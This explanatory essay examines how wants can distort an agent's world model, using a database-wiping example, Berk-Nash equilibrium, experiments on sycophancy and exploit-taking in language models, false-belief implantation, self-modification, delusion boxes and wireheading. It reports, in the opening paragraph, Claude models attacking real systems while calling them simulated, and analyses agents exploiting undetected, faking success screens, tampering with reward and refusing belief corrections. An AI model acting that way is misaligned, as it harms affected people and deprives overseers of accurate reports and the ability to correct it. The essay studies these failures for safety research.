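# Motivated belief formation in agents that evaluate actions with their own world model

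## How an agent judges actions with a model of the world

Motivated belief formation is the process by which someone's wants, and not only evidence, shape what they believe. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied it in people. It also matters for artificial agents, computer programs that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, because many of them choose by predicting what each action would bring about. If an agent's wants distort those predictions, a harmful action can look harmless to it, and good values will not stop it from acting. This problem occurred in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems while saying that the systems were simulated.

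An agent's *world model* is the part that predicts what will happen, including what each available action would cause. An agent that uses its world model to choose actions is *model-based*. *R-WoM* (2025) describes a simple version of this for an agent that operates a computer. The agent proposes several actions, the world model simulates the next few steps after each, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Many actions on a real computer are irreversible or hard to undo, so the agent can't just try each one to see what happens.

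### Prediction and value

Decision theorists write this way of choosing as a formula:

EV(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over the possible outcomes s

Here a is an action, P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent takes action a, and U(s) is how much that outcome is worth. The action's *expected value*, EV(a), is the sum of the worth of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The agent calculates this for every available action and takes the one with the highest result.

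The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the quantity expected utility and illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is therefore worth 5, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the walker had valued the outcomes the same but put the probability of rain at 0.4, leaving the umbrella would have been worth 6, and the walker would have left it.

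Nothing in the formula guarantees that P is right. Theorists often read it as the agent's own degree of belief, the encyclopedia notes, but one can also read it as the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The trouble starts when those two come apart, because an agent can only act on the probabilities it has. (Expected value also has critics as a standard of rational choice. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) on rival theories, discusses risk-aversion and imprecise probabilities among other challenges. But a risk-averse agent with bad probabilities is in trouble too.)

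Some software uses separate components to predict outcomes and to value them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. It consists of three neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. The world model predicts the outcomes of potential actions, the "critic" estimates how valuable those outcomes are, and the "actor" chooses an action.

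Dreamer trains its actor in advance on sequences generated by its world model, so the actor doesn't need to compare possible futures each time it acts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this background planning, and distinguishes it from decision-time planning, in which the agent uses the model while choosing an action. Errors in the model do harm in both cases, but with background planning they become part of the learned policy, where nobody will find them by inspecting a single calculation.

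### What trains each part

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when a reward follows it. The reward is a number, such as points in a game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in model-free RL, the agent learns the best actions directly from interaction with its environment. In model-based RL, feedback from the environment also improves an internal model, which the agent uses to plan.

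The usual design trains prediction and valuation on different signals. Dreamer's world model learns from recorded experience by predicting the next observation, and training adjusts the network to reduce the error. The critic learns to estimate the total future reward, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase it. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), held the world model fixed while the actor and critic learned, so that training them could not alter the model's representations. The world model also learns to predict rewards, but training penalizes it for predicting a reward that never arrives, just as it does for other prediction errors.

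Byrnes argues in *Valence & Beliefs* that the human brain works roughly this way, with a predictive model that learns from its errors and a separate system that makes decisions based on reward. That would explain why people do not spend the day opening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. When they find a wallet empty, the predictive model corrects the belief that it held cash, whether or not they like the result.

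Some designs do not keep the two signals separate. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) cites methods that require a model to be accurate only where values depend on it. This is a sensible way to save effort and does not by itself bias predictions towards pleasant outcomes, but it lets the reward determine where the model may be wrong. If the reward does not depend on whether a database is live or a test copy, such a model need not learn to tell them apart.

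Language models learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Some agents built on them use separate components to choose actions and to predict the results. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), for example, a task agent selects the action and a "language world model" predicts the observation that will follow. More often, one network does both, and it may not contain a world model at all.

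Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a mathematical reason to think that a capable enough agent must. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a chain of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. They then offer it either-or goals. Which branch the agent pursues reveals which one is likelier to succeed, and from enough such choices one can calculate the probability P that a given action leads to a given result. The estimate is off by at most

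√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that handles longer chains of sub-goals with fewer failures therefore needs a better model. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.01, the agent handles chains of 101 sub-goals, and δ = 0.2, the permitted error is about 0.016, which is larger than the probability. So the theorem allows a very competent agent to assign zero probability to a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening. The theorem also covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and it proves that the information exists in the agent's behaviour but doesn't show that the agent plans with it.

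### The database example

Suppose an agent can finish its task by wiping a database. The database is either a test copy, which nobody needs, or live. Finishing the task is worth 10, wiping a live database costs 100, and stopping is worth 0. Let p be the probability, according to the agent's world model, that the database is live. With a test copy the agent gains 10. With a live one it gains 10 and loses 100. So

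EV(wipe) = (1 − p) × 10 + p × (10 − 100) = 10 − 100p

and the agent wipes the database whenever p is below 0.1.

If the evidence, perhaps recent customer orders, supports p = 0.6, wiping is worth −50 and the agent should stop. If its belief is distorted to p = 0.05, the agent calculates that the same act is worth +5 and goes ahead. Its values haven't changed. It still regards losing a live database as ten times as bad as finishing the task is good, and would sincerely say so if asked.

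How far the agent must distort its belief before it acts depends on the probability the evidence supports. Starting from 0.6, the belief has to drop a lot, but if the evidence had supported 0.12, lowering it to 0.09 would have been enough. Stronger values give some protection. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would act only if p were below 0.01, so a belief of 0.05 would no longer be low enough. But no finite penalty will deter an agent that has convinced itself that p = 0.

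Someone who sees only the wipe also cannot tell whether it came from bad values. A second agent might believe what the evidence supports, p = 0.6, but value a live database at only 15. For this agent wiping is worth 10 − 15 × 0.6 = +1, so it wipes too. The two agents need quite different repairs. Richens and colleagues point out that standard methods for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour need its world model as an input.

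Language models choose roughly like this, and stronger ones more so. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models report with the choices they make when a prompt sets how likely something must be before they act, like the 0.1 in the example. The models' choices varied systematically with their degrees of belief. The strongest model came closest to the instructed threshold, while weaker models' thresholds shifted with the framing of the question. Still, a model's reported probability is only a rough guide to whatever drives its action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents through simple grid worlds described in text and found that individual changes in an agent's beliefs did not consistently explain changes in which action it preferred.

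The agent does not have to calculate exactly, however. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that one can usefully ascribe beliefs to an agent that maximises only approximately, such as one that trades expected utility against departures from its default behaviour. The database example only requires that a lower p make wiping more likely.

### Rules against harm

A rule that forbids the agent from ever causing harm still depends on its world model. The rule stops the agent from trading harm against reward, but before it wipes a database, for example, the agent must use the same model to predict whether doing so would cause harm.

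Suppose the rule forbids any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. It blocks the wipe if p, the agent's probability that the database is live, is 0.6 or even 0.05, which makes it stricter than the original sum. But it allows the wipe if p is 0.005. Forbidding any chance of harm above zero would leave the agent able to do hardly anything. The rule can also allow the wipe when p is high. The agent may accept that the database is live but predict that a backup will restore it within the minute, so that the wipe no longer counts as harm.

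A separate checking step has the same weakness if it relies on the same predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes systems in which a world model acts as a verifier, screening or rewriting actions the agent has proposed. If the verifier also treats the live database as a copy, it will approve the wipe.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) describes an agent that computes utility from its learned model of the environment. If its utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, the agent must find something in the model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy". In a worked example, Hibbard notes that the utility function refers to a variable in the agent's model and not to the one in the actual environment. The design is useful because the agent in that example does better when its estimates are accurate, which gives it a motive to keep its observations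 clear, whereas an agent that values observations alone may prefer to falsify them. But the real John Smith benefits only as long as the variable in the model matches his actual health.

Some rules bypass the agent's judgement. If the operating system blocks the agent from deleting anything, the agent cannot delete the database whatever it believes about it, but it also cannot delete test copies.

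### Motivated belief and its relatives

A *motivated belief* is one that differs from what the evidence alone would have produced, because of what the agent wants or was rewarded for. An *honest error* is a false belief that would have been the same whatever the agent wanted. If someone has labelled the live server "test copy", and any agent reading that label would have arrived at p = 0.05, the error is honest, even though the database is still lost.

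To tell them apart, we can hold the evidence fixed and vary what the agent wants. The agent gets the same records but earns its 10 points whether or not it wipes anything. If its estimate rises back to 0.6, wanting the points had lowered it. Past rewards make the test harder, because training may have left a tendency that persists after the incentive is gone. The right comparison is then with an agent that had a different training history, which is seldom available. A motivated belief can also be true by luck, since the evidence supported a 0.4 chance that the database was only a copy.

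*Wishful thinking* is a kind of motivated belief formation in which an agent gives an outcome a higher probability because it wants that outcome. For example, the agent might raise its probability that a database is a test copy from 0.4 to 0.95 because it wants to get on with the job. Motivated beliefs can also favor unwelcome outcomes, as when an agent that has been rewarded for raising alarms comes to overestimate how likely databases are to be live.

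*Motivated reasoning* is selecting or weighing considerations so as to reach a favoured conclusion, as when the agent dwells on the server's reassuring name and passes quickly over the customer orders. *Rationalisation* is giving reasons for an action that the agent favoured on other grounds, and it need not change any belief. The agent may write that the database is surely a copy, with only a 0.05 probability that it is not, while still choosing on the basis of a 0.6 probability. Correcting the written figure would then not change its choice.

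*Self-deception* means acquiring or keeping a false belief through one's own motivated handling of the evidence. Almost everything about the concept is in dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). The traditional account models it on lying to someone else, which seems to require that the same person know the truth and believe the lie. The philosopher Mele's account doesn't require an intention to deceive. In outline, people deceive themselves if their belief is false, their biased treatment of the data caused it, the data favoured the opposite, and they were aware of a significant chance of being wrong yet mistook their reasoning for sound. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. An agent that has read the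 customer orders, explains them away because it wants to finish, and concludes that the database is a copy would be in much the same position, even if it never intended to deceive itself.

### Routes from wants to beliefs

An agent's desires can affect p in several ways. The agent may engage in *belief tampering*, deliberately changing its own beliefs by some means other than learning from evidence. Its planning may lead to *model exploitation*, because a search for the plan with the highest predicted value also finds plans that the model overrates. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that in the board game Diplomacy, a language model that lacked the other players' moves predicted more success for plans than they achieved in the game. Inference and training can also let desires influence predictions, for instance when reward for finished tasks adjusts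 the same network that estimates p. Finally, the agent may attend selectively. Byrnes points out that even a model that learns faithfully from its input learns only from what the agent chooses to look at.

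## How a wrong model makes a harmful action look best and then survives

An agent can repeatedly make the same harmful choice even when its desires don't distort its beliefs. A *misspecified model*, a world model whose available hypotheses do not include the truth, is enough. Experience often fails to expose the error because the agent learns from the results of actions it chose using the faulty model.

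### Berk-Nash equilibrium

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) works out which actions and beliefs such an agent can settle on. The agent has a fixed set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every result of every action. It takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs, observes the result, and updates by Bayes' rule, which shifts the odds towards the hypotheses that made that result more probable. It then chooses again using the updated beliefs.

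If the truth is not among the hypotheses, the updating still leads somewhere. It favours the hypothesis with the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the truth, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts. For a single action the divergence is

K(θ) = Σ Q(y) × ln( Q(y) / Q_θ(y) ), summed over the possible results y

where Q(y) is the true probability of result y and Q_θ(y) is the probability that hypothesis θ gives it. K is zero for a perfect match and grows when a hypothesis gives low probability to things that happen often.

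If a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and an agent considers only 50 and 60 per cent possible, the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true distribution to these two hypotheses are about 0.19 and 0.09. Each toss multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by e^0.10 on average, so after 100 tosses they have typically grown about 25,000-fold. The agent has updated correctly, yet it is now almost certain that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

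When the agent can choose among several actions, each action's divergence is weighted by how often the agent takes it. Evidence therefore doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes, so only the hypotheses themselves limit those beliefs.

A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is behaviour that is optimal given some belief that includes only the hypotheses that best fit the data this behaviour produces. The better-known Nash equilibrium requires the belief to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

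In one example, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises, and then watches the next performance. The two performances are independent, so a better one usually follows a bad one whatever the instructor does. In the instructor's model, however, the next performance equals the last one plus the effect of the feedback and some noise. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, criticism will seem to improve the next performance by about 0.8 standard deviations, and praise will seem to worsen it by as much. In equilibrium the instructor criticises even some above-average performances, even though this hurts the instructor's reputation. Teaching more students won't correct the belief, because the data keep confirming it.

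### A log that never reports damage

The same thing can happen to the agent that gains 10 for finishing its task and loses 100 for wiping a live database. Suppose it meets many databases, of which 60 per cent are live, and reads a log after each wipe. The log never reports damage, because the complaints go to another department. But under every hypothesis the agent can consider, the log catches 90 per cent of the damage. The agent is uncertain only about p, the share of databases that are live.

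A hypothesis p predicts a damage report after a fraction 0.9p of wipes. Since no report ever comes, its divergence is −ln(1 − 0.9p), which is 0.78 for p = 0.6, 0.05 for p = 0.05, and zero for p = 0. Each wipe without a report roughly doubles the odds of p = 0.05 against p = 0.6, and ten multiply them by about 1,500. The agent's estimate of p falls towards zero, where a wipe looks worth +10, although the true average is −50.

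The agent's first estimate determines which of two stable outcomes it reaches. If it starts at 0.6, it never wipes anything, so it sees no misleading logs and keeps its correct estimate. If it starts at 0.08, just under the 0.1 at which wiping stops being worthwhile, it wipes a database, sees a quiet log, and becomes more confident in its wrong estimate.

An occasional damage report would not be enough to correct the agent's model. If the log recorded 5 per cent of the damage, reports would follow 3 per cent of wipes. The agent, still assuming that the log records 90 per cent, would conclude that only about 3 per cent of databases are live and keep wiping databases.

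In the main version of Esponda and Pouzo's framework, players observe their own payoffs, whereas the agent in this example never finds out that it lost 100. Not seeing the loss makes the trap easier to fall into, but it is also realistic when the harm is done to somebody else.

One fix is to let the agent consider that the log is broken. This helps, but the log would be quiet whether it was broken or the databases were copies. The agent's choice between these explanations will therefore depend on how plausible it found each one beforehand, unless it checks the log some other way.

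### Language models in "epistemic traps"

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models using *Berk-Nash rationalizability*, a looser concept than the equilibrium. A set of actions is rationalizable if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from a mix of actions in the set. The term does not refer to rationalization in the sense of making excuses. The concept also covers agents that keep switching between actions and never settle.

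Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The agent either agrees with the user or honestly corrects them. Let p_S be the true chance that the user approves of agreement, and p_H the true chance that the user approves of honesty. The agent's model has only one adjustable number, θ. It assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who likes both. If the agent agrees a fraction π of the time, the best-fitting value is

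θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

Suppose agreeing wins approval with probability p_S = 0.6 and honesty with probability p_H = 0.8, so honesty is the better policy. An agent that always agrees learns θ* = 0.6, infers that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns θ* = 0.2 and stays honest. Now suppose users are harder to please, with p_S = 0.3 and p_H = 0.4. An agent that agrees infers that honesty would win approval 70 per cent of the time, so it switches. Honesty then wins approval only 40 per cent of the time, so the agent infers that agreeing would win it 60 per cent of the time and switches back. An agent with a correct model would be honest whenever p_H exceeded p_S, but this agent is sure to end up honest only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it.

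To model deception, Xu and colleagues give the agent a choice between a safe action and an exploit that yields a high reward unless someone detects it. The agent can only consider detection risks within a fixed interval. If the whole interval lies below the risk at which the exploit stops being worthwhile, the agent will keep exploiting forever, because no number of failures can push its estimate above the interval.

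They tested both predictions on six models: GPT-5 Nano, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and two versions of Qwen. They did not retrain the models. Each prompt instead listed the model's ten most recent choices and their rewards as a substitute for learning.

In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose AGREE or CORRECT to maximise a satisfaction score. The experimenters tried 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, running each ten times for 50 rounds. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicted it. Results varied widely from run to run when both probabilities were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

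In the deception experiment, a safe report earned 10, a successful exploit earned 100 and a detected one cost 100. Exploiting is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of detection is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

The true risk of detection ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the prompts gave the models one of three outlooks. "Overconfident" models, whose prompt put the risk below 10 per cent, exploited almost every time, even when detection was certain. "Pessimistic" models, whose prompt put it above 90 per cent, almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. "Conflicted" models were told to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. They exploited less as the true risk rose, but often did not stop completely above 0.45.

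Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's prior beliefs determine its safety, which does not vary gradually with the size of the reward. They recommend designing agents that cannot represent the optimistic beliefs that would justify harm.

### Does the reward really matter so little?

In their own theory, the reward matters more than that conclusion suggests. The 0.45 threshold comes from the payoffs. If the penalty for detection had been 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would have been 90/1,100, or about 0.08. An agent able to believe in risks of up to 0.1 would then no longer be trapped, because repeated detection would push its estimate to 0.1, above the threshold, and make it stop. The deception experiment could not show this because its payoffs never changed. In the sycophancy experiment, the chance of reward moved the models between honesty and agreement.

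The sycophancy results also have a simpler explanation. A model that repeats whatever just earned a reward and switches after a failure would get stuck when both probabilities are high and flip back and forth when both are low, even if it had no model of users.

The deception results have a bigger problem, which is that the prompts changed more than the model's estimate of the risk. The overconfident prompt gave a low estimate but also included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that follows instructions will then keep exploiting whatever it believes. The pessimistic prompt included the instruction that safety was the highest priority, which changes the model's values as well as its predictions. These experiments therefore show that a prompt can make a model behave like an agent with a fixed belief. Showing that the model is optimising against such a belief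 would require evidence of the belief besides the behaviour.

### Implanted beliefs

Researchers have looked for such signs by giving models false beliefs on purpose. The most successful method is *synthetic document finetuning*. One language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers then train another model on them.

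In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared document training with prompting and with direct edits to a network's stored facts. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One false fact was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For document training, they used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They then checked whether the model relied on the fact in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether the belief survived a challenge.

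Both prompting and document training changed what the models did in these tasks, except with the most absurd facts. But when the researchers told a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, prompted models often dropped the claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it. The same happened in debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Writing up to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, also had almost no effect on a document-trained Qwen model's belief. The model sometimes acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice and then settled on 450°F anyway.

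The implanted beliefs had limits. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, including those implanted by prompting. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model, could pick out most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training on documents. The model may still have believed the claims these probes picked out, since the probes may have detected some other quirk of the synthetic documents.

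A false belief can also change a model's other beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept more of its unrelated beliefs but did not always update the related ones.

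*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) comes closest to testing how a prompt affects a belief. Given a false fact in its prompt, an ordinary Qwen3-8B model sometimes used the fact but almost always cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, only 9 per cent of its answers used the fact without citing the prompt. That figure was 86 per cent for new facts after the researchers trained the model on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with the matching fact in the prompt for each document.

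The researchers also used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words. When the original model processed answers that treated the false fact in its prompt as true, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more often than they did without that fact in the prompt. This did not happen in the trained model, which suggests that the original model was answering as if the fact were true without believing it, while the trained model had come closer to believing it.

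Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that their trained model believes prompted facts about its own situation, because they measured only its behaviour when testing those facts. A low risk of detection is a fact of this kind. Their experiments used much smaller models than most of those in *Epistemic Traps*, so we can't determine from them what happened in that paper's models. But the experiments make it hard to treat obedience to a prompt as evidence of belief.

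Training a model on documents can change its values as well as its beliefs. Anthropic trains Claude on documents that reflect the constitution it wrote for the model, and reports that this helps reduce misaligned behaviour in tests designed to tempt the model. A change in behaviour after such training could therefore come from changed beliefs or changed values. When the documents make a narrow factual claim, such as the temperature of an oven, a change of belief is the more natural explanation.

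### Where motive could come in

The false beliefs in these implantation experiments are not motivated. The researchers chose the oven temperature, and the model would have learned it regardless of its goals. An agent can therefore act on a false belief, defend it in argument and keep it after long reflection without having a motive to believe it.

The database agent is a less obvious case, because its values did affect what it came to believe. Suppose a second agent also starts with an estimate of 0.08 but counts the loss of a live database as 1,000. It never wipes anything, so it never sees a quiet log and its estimate stays at 0.08, while the first agent's sinks towards zero. Their beliefs differ because their values differ, but if they swapped logs, each would reach the other's conclusion. Their values affected which evidence they collected but not how they interpreted it, so the error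 is honest given the evidence. It would not be honest if the agent avoided checking the log because it preferred not to know, as people sometimes do.

Neither experiment by Xu and colleagues varied the model's incentives while holding the evidence fixed. In the deception game, the payoffs stayed the same. In the sycophancy game, approval was both the model's goal and its only evidence about the user, so the experimenters could not change one without changing the other. A cleaner experiment would show a model the same record of past detections each time, vary only the reward for a successful exploit, and ask it to estimate the chance of detection. If the estimate fell as the reward grew, that would be evidence of motivated belief.

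Berk-Nash theory also takes the agent's set of hypotheses as given. If training had rewarded the database agent for never doubting the log, those rewards would have shaped the belief before the agent read any entries.

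## Whether a rational agent would choose to corrupt its own model

An agent can acquire a false belief without choosing to, as the database agent did when it trusted its quiet log. It might also change its beliefs on purpose. Suppose the agent has good evidence that the probability p of the database being live is 0.6, and it discovers that it can edit its own memory. If it lowered p to 0.05, it would estimate the value of wiping the database at +5 instead of −50.

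### Judging the plan by present beliefs

The standard argument is that a rational agent would refuse to corrupt its own model. It has to decide on the edit before the edit takes effect, so it uses its current beliefs. Editing its memory doesn't change the database, so its current model gives the plan "lower p to 0.05, then wipe" the same 60 per cent chance of destroying a live database as wiping it straight away, and the same value of −50. Stopping is worth 0, so the agent stops.

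Omohundro argued informally that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals. Building on that argument, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a general result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, with every action the agent both does something in the world and picks the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow from the next step onwards. If the agent starts out choosing optimally, judges the future by its current utility function, and predicts what its rewritten self would do, then every policy it installs will also choose optimally by the original utility function.

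The proof covers changes to policies and utility functions while holding the agent's beliefs fixed. It is still relevant to the database example, because lowering p matters only if it changes what the agent does next. Lowering p to 0.05 amounts to installing a policy of wiping, which the agent would reject.

The agent still has reason to learn whether the database is live. A free test that showed this for certain would let the agent wipe a copy and spare a live database, so the test is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. The agent's belief after the test would depend on whether the database is live, whereas the edit sets its probability to 0.05 in either case.

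The same argument gives the agent a reason to protect beliefs that are already wrong. Suppose the agent has arrived at p = 0.05 and an engineer offers to reset p to 0.6. The agent calculates that it would then stop and earn 0, giving up a plan worth +5, so it declines. It would still welcome the free test, which it now values at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Hibbard similarly argues that a learning agent can't see the advantage of a more accurate model by looking ahead with the old one, so it has to find the better model by looking back over its history.

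### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the agent's utility depends on what happens in the world, the agent foresees how an edit to its model would change its later choices, and it evaluates the whole plan using only its present model and values.

A further condition is that the agent's predictive model is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption. Suppose instead that a customer can read the agent's beliefs and will pay a sum worth 80 to any agent that sincerely puts p below 0.1. Lowering p and then wiping is now worth −50 + 80 = +30 by the agent's current model, so a rational agent would make the edit. People can be in a similar position when others reward them for sincere confidence. But this agent knows,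 when it makes the edit, that it will probably destroy a live database. It accepts the damage in exchange for the payment and does not use the false belief to evaluate the plan.

### The delusion box

Many artificial agents pursue a signal rather than an outcome in the world. Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined giving such an agent a *delusion box*, a device that alters its observations before they reach it. In Hibbard's account of their argument, the agent chooses a program for the box along with each ordinary action. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to always show the maximum reward.

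The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, let the maximum reward be 1, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, since at worst the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore prefers the box whenever

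P > rP + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent receives a reward of r = 0.8 in ordinary life, the box is the better choice once P exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The threshold is about 0.67 for an agent receiving only 0.5 and about 0.99 for one receiving 0.99, so an agent that already receives high reward needs to be surer. These thresholds compare the worst case for the box with the best case for the alternative, so an agent might well choose the box at a lower P. It can also explore until it is nearly certain. Hibbard cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal style.

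Ring and Orseau argued that even an agent whose only goal is to predict its next observation correctly would use the box, because the easiest observations to predict are those it has programmed itself. The exception was a knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers histories to which its model gave a low probability. They argued that it would not consistently choose the box.

*Wireheading* is the common name for short-circuiting a reward like this. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes, and neglected to eat and sleep.

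An agent can wirehead without having any false beliefs. Suppose the database agent gets 10 points whenever a status screen reads "finished, no damage". It can wipe the database and alter the screen while remaining 60 per cent sure that the database was live. Its world model correctly predicts what the screen will show, and the fault is in its goal, which is to make the screen show that message. Better predictions would only help it falsify the screen more reliably.

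The agent's beliefs may become less accurate later if the screen is also its source of information about the database. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deters tampering, because an agent that shares its observations with its reward function may need them to be accurate in order to act well. If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent can corrupt that sensor and still observe the world accurately. Separate sensors therefore protect the agent's beliefs but give it more reason to tamper with its reward.

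### When later beliefs do the grading

Now suppose the agent does care about databases, but scores each plan using the beliefs it will have when the plan is over. "Lower p to 0.05, then wipe" scores +5, which beats stopping. Lowering p to 0 instead scores +10, so the agent prefers the most flattering belief. It can prefer this edit even while predicting real damage at p = 0.6, because the damage doesn't affect the score. People who enjoy pleasant beliefs for their own sake have a similar incentive.

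Everitt and colleagues prove the corresponding result for values. They call an agent *hedonistic* if it judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Such an agent's optimal choice is to install a utility function that gives everything the top score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and uses the bug to set its utility to 1 for every position. After that, it only has to keep anyone from changing the function back.

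The same agent would leave the bug alone if it judged the future by its present utility function. It would foresee that its altered self would have no reason to play well and would lose games that its present self wants to win. The theorem shows that the agent will not change its utility function, but if that function measures reward, the agent could still use a delusion box by altering the chess program to give it a high reward for lost games.

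An agent can also have separate evaluators at the same time. If one part makes plans and another scores them, the planner can gain by misleading the scorer. Some accounts of human thinking divide the mind in roughly this way.

### Drifting into corruption

An agent may also corrupt its own model because it never considers that doing so could change its later actions. Suppose the database agent can delete its file of customer orders, which frees disk space worth 1. Those orders are its evidence that the database is live, and without them its estimated probability of that would fall to 0.05. The agent plans to stop without wiping the database, and it assumes it will still do so after deleting the file. It therefore values deletion at +1 and deletes the file. Its estimate then falls, and it wipes the database. Under its original beliefs, deleting the file and wiping the database is worth 1 −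 50 = −49, so an agent that foresaw the change would have kept the file.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent *ignorant* if it doesn't foresee how modifying itself would change its behavior, and *realistic* if it does. They prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, since it expects to behave the same way afterwards. It doesn't seek out a convenient belief, but it won't give up anything to avoid one either.

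| Type of agent | Judges outcomes by | Expects later actions to follow | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either its current or its future policy | Makes itself easy to satisfy, then cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | Resists correction |

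Ordinary training methods may produce both ignorant and realistic agents. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, suggest that the difference depends on how an algorithm estimates the value of an action. *Off-policy* methods usually assume that the agent will act optimally afterwards, so they overlook the possibility that the action will make its later choices worse. *On-policy* methods estimate value from the agent's actual behaviour, including any bad behaviour that follows a modification. In at least some settings, this seems to make the agent take its own corruption into account.

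### Basing utility on the world model

Hibbard proposed to remedy the delusion box by computing utility from the world model, as in the John Smith example. He arrived at the idea partly by introspection. He could neither see nor hear his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He was judging their happiness from his mental model.

In one of Hibbard's worked examples, the agent watches a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it guesses the next value correctly. By watching, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it turns on a delusion box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

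The agent's motive to keep observing the world depends on the world remaining unpredictable. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing and loses nothing by deluding itself. He gives two examples but no proof that covers a broad class of agents.

The designer's description of what to value might also match nothing in the learned model, or match the wrong thing. If "live database" came to match "server with a live-sounding name", the agent could satisfy its utility function by renaming the server.

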